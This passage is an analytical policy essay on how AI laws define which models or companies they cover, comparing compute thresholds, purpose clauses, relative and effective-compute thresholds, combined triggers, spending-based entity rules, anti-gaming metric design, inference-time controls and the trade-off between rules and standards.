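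The draft also lets people keep running existing models, on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more harmful successor. The assumption was easier to defend when the draft appeared in November 2025 than a year later, when METR attributed most of the faster progress at Anthropic to AI. If today's best models can already substantially help develop more harmful successors, a cap on new training would leave them in use, and governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

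## Designing rules that depend less on one proxy

MIRI's draft treaty makes up for an unreliable proxy by setting it very strictly. Few legislatures would accept so much overinclusion, so most need other ways to keep a rule close to its purpose. None of the many proposals deals equally well with poor fit, drift and gaming.

### Stating the purpose

A purpose clause states what a law is for, and it can also require courts to interpret every other provision in the way that best serves that purpose. Even judges who normally follow the literal text must then consider the purpose, because the text requires it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends such clauses for compute thresholds.

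Clauses that instruct judges to serve the law's purpose work mainly against gaming. Suppose two companies jointly train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, each supplying half, and each claims that it is not a frontier developer in California because it used less than 10^26 itself. A judge following such a clause would have good grounds to reject that argument. The clause would do little about drift, though, since no judge will read 10^26 as 10^25 even if training has become more efficient.

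The article concedes that there is little empirical evidence for or against purpose clauses, although several important court decisions have relied on them. A clause's effect also depends on how broadly it states the purpose. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned the distribution of technology designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. Howard Coble, a congressman who helped write it, said the drafters were aiming at "black boxes", physical devices with almost no lawful use. These devices never appeared. Instead, people shared decryption software online, and courts applied the ban to the software and even to links to it, which raised free-speech objections. A clause that named black boxes as the target might have kept software out of the ban, while one that named piracy would have supported the courts. Congress would have had to choose between the two without knowing that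 the choice would matter.

### Regulating the purpose directly

A legislature can also write a rule that uses no proxy. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 declares contracts and combinations "in restraint of trade" illegal. It sets no market share or price that a company could stay just below, and its central ban has lasted from the railway era into the software era.

Read literally, those words would forbid almost any contract, since a farmer who agrees to sell a cow to one buyer can no longer sell it to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court therefore limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. Judges later added firmer rules, such as an automatic ban on price-fixing between competitors. Courts thus added proxies case by case, but they could also drop one that served the law's purpose badly, as the Supreme Court did in 2007 when it abandoned a 96-year-old rule that automatically barred manufacturers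 from setting minimum retail prices.

The drawback is uncertainty, since a business may learn what counts as unreasonable only after years in court. This is tolerable in antitrust law because the harm from a cartel is mostly financial and a court can award damages, whereas no court can reverse a pandemic.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, objects that no law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is truer of American law than of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce it. New York came close to such a requirement with a ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk, but it removed the ban before the law took effect.

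Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. The public depends heavily on developers to find them. This is a strong objection to using dangerous properties to decide which companies a law covers, but a weaker objection to requiring companies that are already covered to control dangers.

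### Review and amendment

Scheduled reviews are meant to catch drift. American agencies already have to review many of their rules, but *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that they often treat the task as a formality. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites more encouraging evidence from a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure. Every agency surveyed said that periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time, especially when the science behind a rule was changing. Agencies were also more likely to carry out reviews scheduled at a fixed interval, such as every five years.

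The agencies were describing their own work, so the survey is better evidence that reviews can help than that they usually do. Still, reviews seem most useful in fast-changing subjects like AI. A legislature could make a review harder to fake by specifying what it must contain. A review of a compute threshold, for example, might have to list unremarkable models above the threshold and models below it that outperformed them.

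A review is of little use if nobody can act on it. California's reviewers can only recommend that the legislature make changes, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold itself. American federal agencies can usually amend their own rules, but the process is slow because the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires them to publish a draft, take public comments, publish the final rule and wait another 30 days before it takes effect.

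An agency can move faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. It can also skip comments if it has good cause, or publish non-binding guidance. An agency that stretches these exceptions may lose in court. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites the rapid revision of the chip export rules in 2023 as evidence that agencies will move quickly on AI, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. A regulator of AI models would not automatically have the same exemption.

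American courts have also become less deferential to agencies. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses Chevron deference and the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance. If Congress wants an agency to update a threshold, it should therefore say so explicitly.

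Another way to speed up amendments is to let the industry write rules under government supervision. The Cato Institute describes FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, as part of a framework that keeps pace with its industry. An article in Lawfare discusses a similar body that the executive branch is considering for AI. The body's rules would be legally binding on all frontier developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. The body would still need a definition of a frontier developer.

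Officials can use fast amendments to correct drift and gaming, but only if they want to. Officials who can tighten a threshold quickly can usually also loosen it quickly, as the Commerce Department did for the H200.

### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A compute threshold can be set relative to the largest training run so far, so that it rises as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe a rule that would cover new models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. A regulator could recalculate the threshold every three months.

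This keeps the number of covered models fairly steady. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, 7 new models fell within that range in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Over the same period, the total number above a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 to 54. Kumar and Manning forecast that the yearly count will stay similarly steady through 2028, but with a wide margin of error, from 6 to 35 models in any one year.

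The weakness is that a dangerous model escapes once the frontier has moved on. If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, a new run the size of today's largest falls outside the threshold after

log 10 / log g years.

Suppose a relative threshold covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. If the largest model's compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, as it has recently, a model trained with as much compute as today's largest would no longer be covered after 17 to 20 months. Better training methods shorten that time. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could match the abilities of today's largest model without being covered after only 10 or 11 months. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes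 from its absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier.

A relative threshold is also harder for developers to plan for, because it depends on their competitors' training runs. If one company trained a model ten times larger than any other, all its competitors' new models could drop out of coverage at the next recalculation, even though they would be no safer.

Another proposal is to adjust the compute count for efficiency, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute a model's training would have required with the methods of a particular year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2026 has used the equivalent of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency, and a threshold of 10^25 in 2023 terms would cover it. This suits a law meant to cover every model above a certain ability. But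 *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and the result depends on which measure of performance the regulator picks.

### Combining triggers

A law can apply only to models that meet two conditions, or to models that meet either one. For example, the conditions might be training compute above 10^26 FLOP and a high score on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP might score low on the test, while one trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP scores high. A law that requires both conditions would cover neither model, while a law that requires either one would cover both.

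The table shows how this affects errors, assuming that each condition alone catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and that the conditions make mistakes independently.

| Trigger | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| A and B | 64 per cent | 4 per cent |
| A or B | 96 per cent | 36 per cent |
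| Any two of A, B and C | 90 per cent | 10 per cent |

Joining conditions with "and" suits a rule with heavy duties, where wrongly covering a model does a lot of damage, while "or" suits a rule that only requires a report. Requiring any two of three conditions wrongly covers fewer models and misses fewer than a single condition does, but it means paying for three measurements.

A rule that combines several proxies can require a model to meet all of them or any one of them. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. The EU AI Act can cover a model that falls below its compute threshold if the Commission designates it. Rules that require every condition are much easier to evade, because failing one is enough to escape. The 2022 US chip export rule applied only to chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links, so Nvidia only had to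 slow the links.

The gains in the table shrink when the conditions misclassify the same models. Compute and training cost are nearly the same measurement in different units, and a distilled model that is cheap to train can fall below both thresholds. A second condition helps most when it measures something different from the first, such as what the model can do or how many people use it.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

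Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law target companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI systems in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and take no position on what duties the law should impose, which could range from publishing information to the kind of supervision that nuclear plants receive. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office.

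Supporters of regulating AI developers as whole companies compare them to banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, since a pill seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change all the time, and mismanagement can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI models also change quickly, and their safety depends on how the developer monitors and protects them.

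Some dangers also don't belong to any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's security systems. In another of their examples, a developer has a powerful agent that knows nothing about making pathogens and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a safety test, even though using them together would be dangerous.

A rule that applies to companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their systems, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability in the systems it is training, storing or running, and report separately on big decisions in between.

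Unlike the state laws' revenue test, a test based on research spending would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Because it includes planned spending, it would also cover a fast-growing company without waiting for the next year.

But spending is still a proxy, and companies could game it. A developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat connected companies as one. Such a trick would also be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

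Accounting is a harder problem, because lawmakers would have to define which costs count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some common recommendations, such as counting only a single complete training run and excluding discarded attempts, would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. A spending test that covers all research avoids that gap. However, the sample text counts only work aimed, expressly or foreseeably, at something like general human ability, so a company could label some of its work as robotics or chip design and dispute whether the rest counts.

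Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that their rule would miss dangerous developers behind the frontier. The official training of DeepSeek's V3 would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a capable model's final training run can cost far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think entity-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be enough if models like that could help people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining risk. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

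They also discuss a compromise in which training one large model brings the whole company under the law. The American state laws already do something like this, although many of their reporting duties still depend on particular models. The compromise keeps the weaknesses of the compute threshold, but once a model crossed it, regulators could look at everything the company does.

### Making a metric harder to game

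*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) collects methods for making metrics more robust. The one that takes the least effort is to imagine, before adopting a metric, how people will get around it. Someone who tried this on the 2022 chip rule would probably have thought of a fast chip with slow links. Manheim warns that such exercises are often done badly, and that banning every trick in advance can leave people too little freedom to find better ways of reaching the goal.

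Using several measures, which Manheim calls diversification, reduces errors as well as gaming. The factory described earlier scored 2 points above average on an audit whose error varied as much as its real safety did, so its expected safety was only 1 point above average. If it averages 2 points above on four such audits with independent errors, the variance of the error falls to a quarter, and its expected safety is

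2 × 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 1.6 points above average.

If half of each audit's error variance comes from a mistake that all four share, the figure is only about 1.2. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining metrics could be a key defence against Goodhart's law, but leave the idea for future work. Manheim points out that more exams do not help if students can cheat on all of them in the same way.

His other methods keep people uncertain about how they will be measured. A regulator can keep a metric secret, choose its components or weights at random, or settle part of it after everyone has acted. A developer that does not know which test matters has less reason to train for any one test. But people gradually work out a secret metric by seeing who passes, and random weights may reward something unimportant. Choosing a measure afterwards delays feedback and lets the people who choose it favour their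 friends.

These methods also conflict with the basic principle that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act. A company can base its sales staff's bonuses on a secret formula, but a state that fined drivers for exceeding a secret speed limit would give them even less notice than the law Montana's court struck down. Manheim acknowledges that public authorities face a higher burden of fairness and that the law may require transparency.

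The conflict is smaller if a regulator hides only the details of the measurement. Students know the syllabus but not the exam questions, and taxpayers know the tax code but not whose returns the authorities will check. An AI regulator could likewise publish the dangerous abilities it tests for and the level that matters, keep the test items private, and draw them at random from a large pool. It could also respond to a surprising result with an investigation instead of an automatic penalty, so that the developer has a chance to answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions a similar approach, in which regulators watch for training runs that fall below a threshold but show signs of evasion, such as splitting up a run or outsourcing part of it.

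### Controls on running models

In September 2026 Ansari reviewed 20 measures that apply at inference, when people run the finished model, instead of during training. These measures mostly address drift, because they still work when developers shift computing power from training to inference.

| Type of measure | Deployable now | Two to three years away | Needs five to ten years of research | Speculative |
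|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies that sell access to models already count the tokens in each request, including those the model uses to reason before answering. They also limit how fast customers can send requests, control which tools an agent may use, and can cut customers off. Proving cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular answer needs years more research. Of these measures, only the use of each request's electricity consumption as a regulatory tool is speculative.

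A rating of "deployable" means only that a major company already uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari gave the ratings himself. A second person rated seven of the measures, agreed with him on five and was more cautious about the other two.

Most of the measures also depend on an honest company running the model. Ansari found none adequate against a capable state that runs models itself. The ratings do not cover people who run open models on their own computers. Monitoring every request would intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

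Inference measures also introduce new proxies. A user can get around a limit on requests by opening several accounts, and a high token count may come from either a novelist or a hacker. Inference measures are a useful addition for the large commercial services, where most people use AI, but they can't replace training rules for models that anyone can download.

### Rules and standards

All of these remedies involve a choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as "drive safely". Rules are predictable, but people can game them. Standards are flexible but expensive to apply, because an official or judge has to decide whether someone met the goal.

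Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that officials spend $20 million researching and writing a precise rule, and $10,000 each time they apply it. A standard costs $1 million to write, but each decision takes $500,000 of expert work. The rule is cheaper overall from the 39th decision onward. If technology makes the rule obsolete every year, officials need at least 39 decisions a year to justify rewriting it. A rule is therefore more likely to be cheaper when there are many similar cases, and a standard when technology changes quickly.

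Deciding whom an AI law covers means sorting thousands of models a year, mostly before training, so a numerical rule works better for that step. Far fewer companies then have to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier. These companies have the skill to satisfy almost any checklist without becoming safer, and the dangers change with each generation of models, so a standard works better for regulating their conduct. One example is a duty to reduce catastrophic risk to a reasonable level. The EU roughly follows this division. The American states use a numerical rule to decide whom the law covers, but mostly hold companies to frameworks the companies write themselves.

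How well a standard works depends on the people who apply it, and governments have few experts on frontier AI. A regulator that can't judge a developer's evidence will tend to accept the developer's conclusion. Until it can hire enough experts or rely on independent ones, it may do better with some crude fixed requirements, such as outside testing before release and a deadline for reporting incidents.

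Hiring software needs a different mix of rules and standards, because thousands of employers use it and few have technical staff. A simple rule that every employer must declare whether software ranks or rejects its applicants would be easy to understand and follow. Courts could then apply the broader standard in discrimination law to the cases that go wrong. Treaties need numbers most, because rival governments have to check each other's compliance and neither will accept the other's view of what is reasonable.
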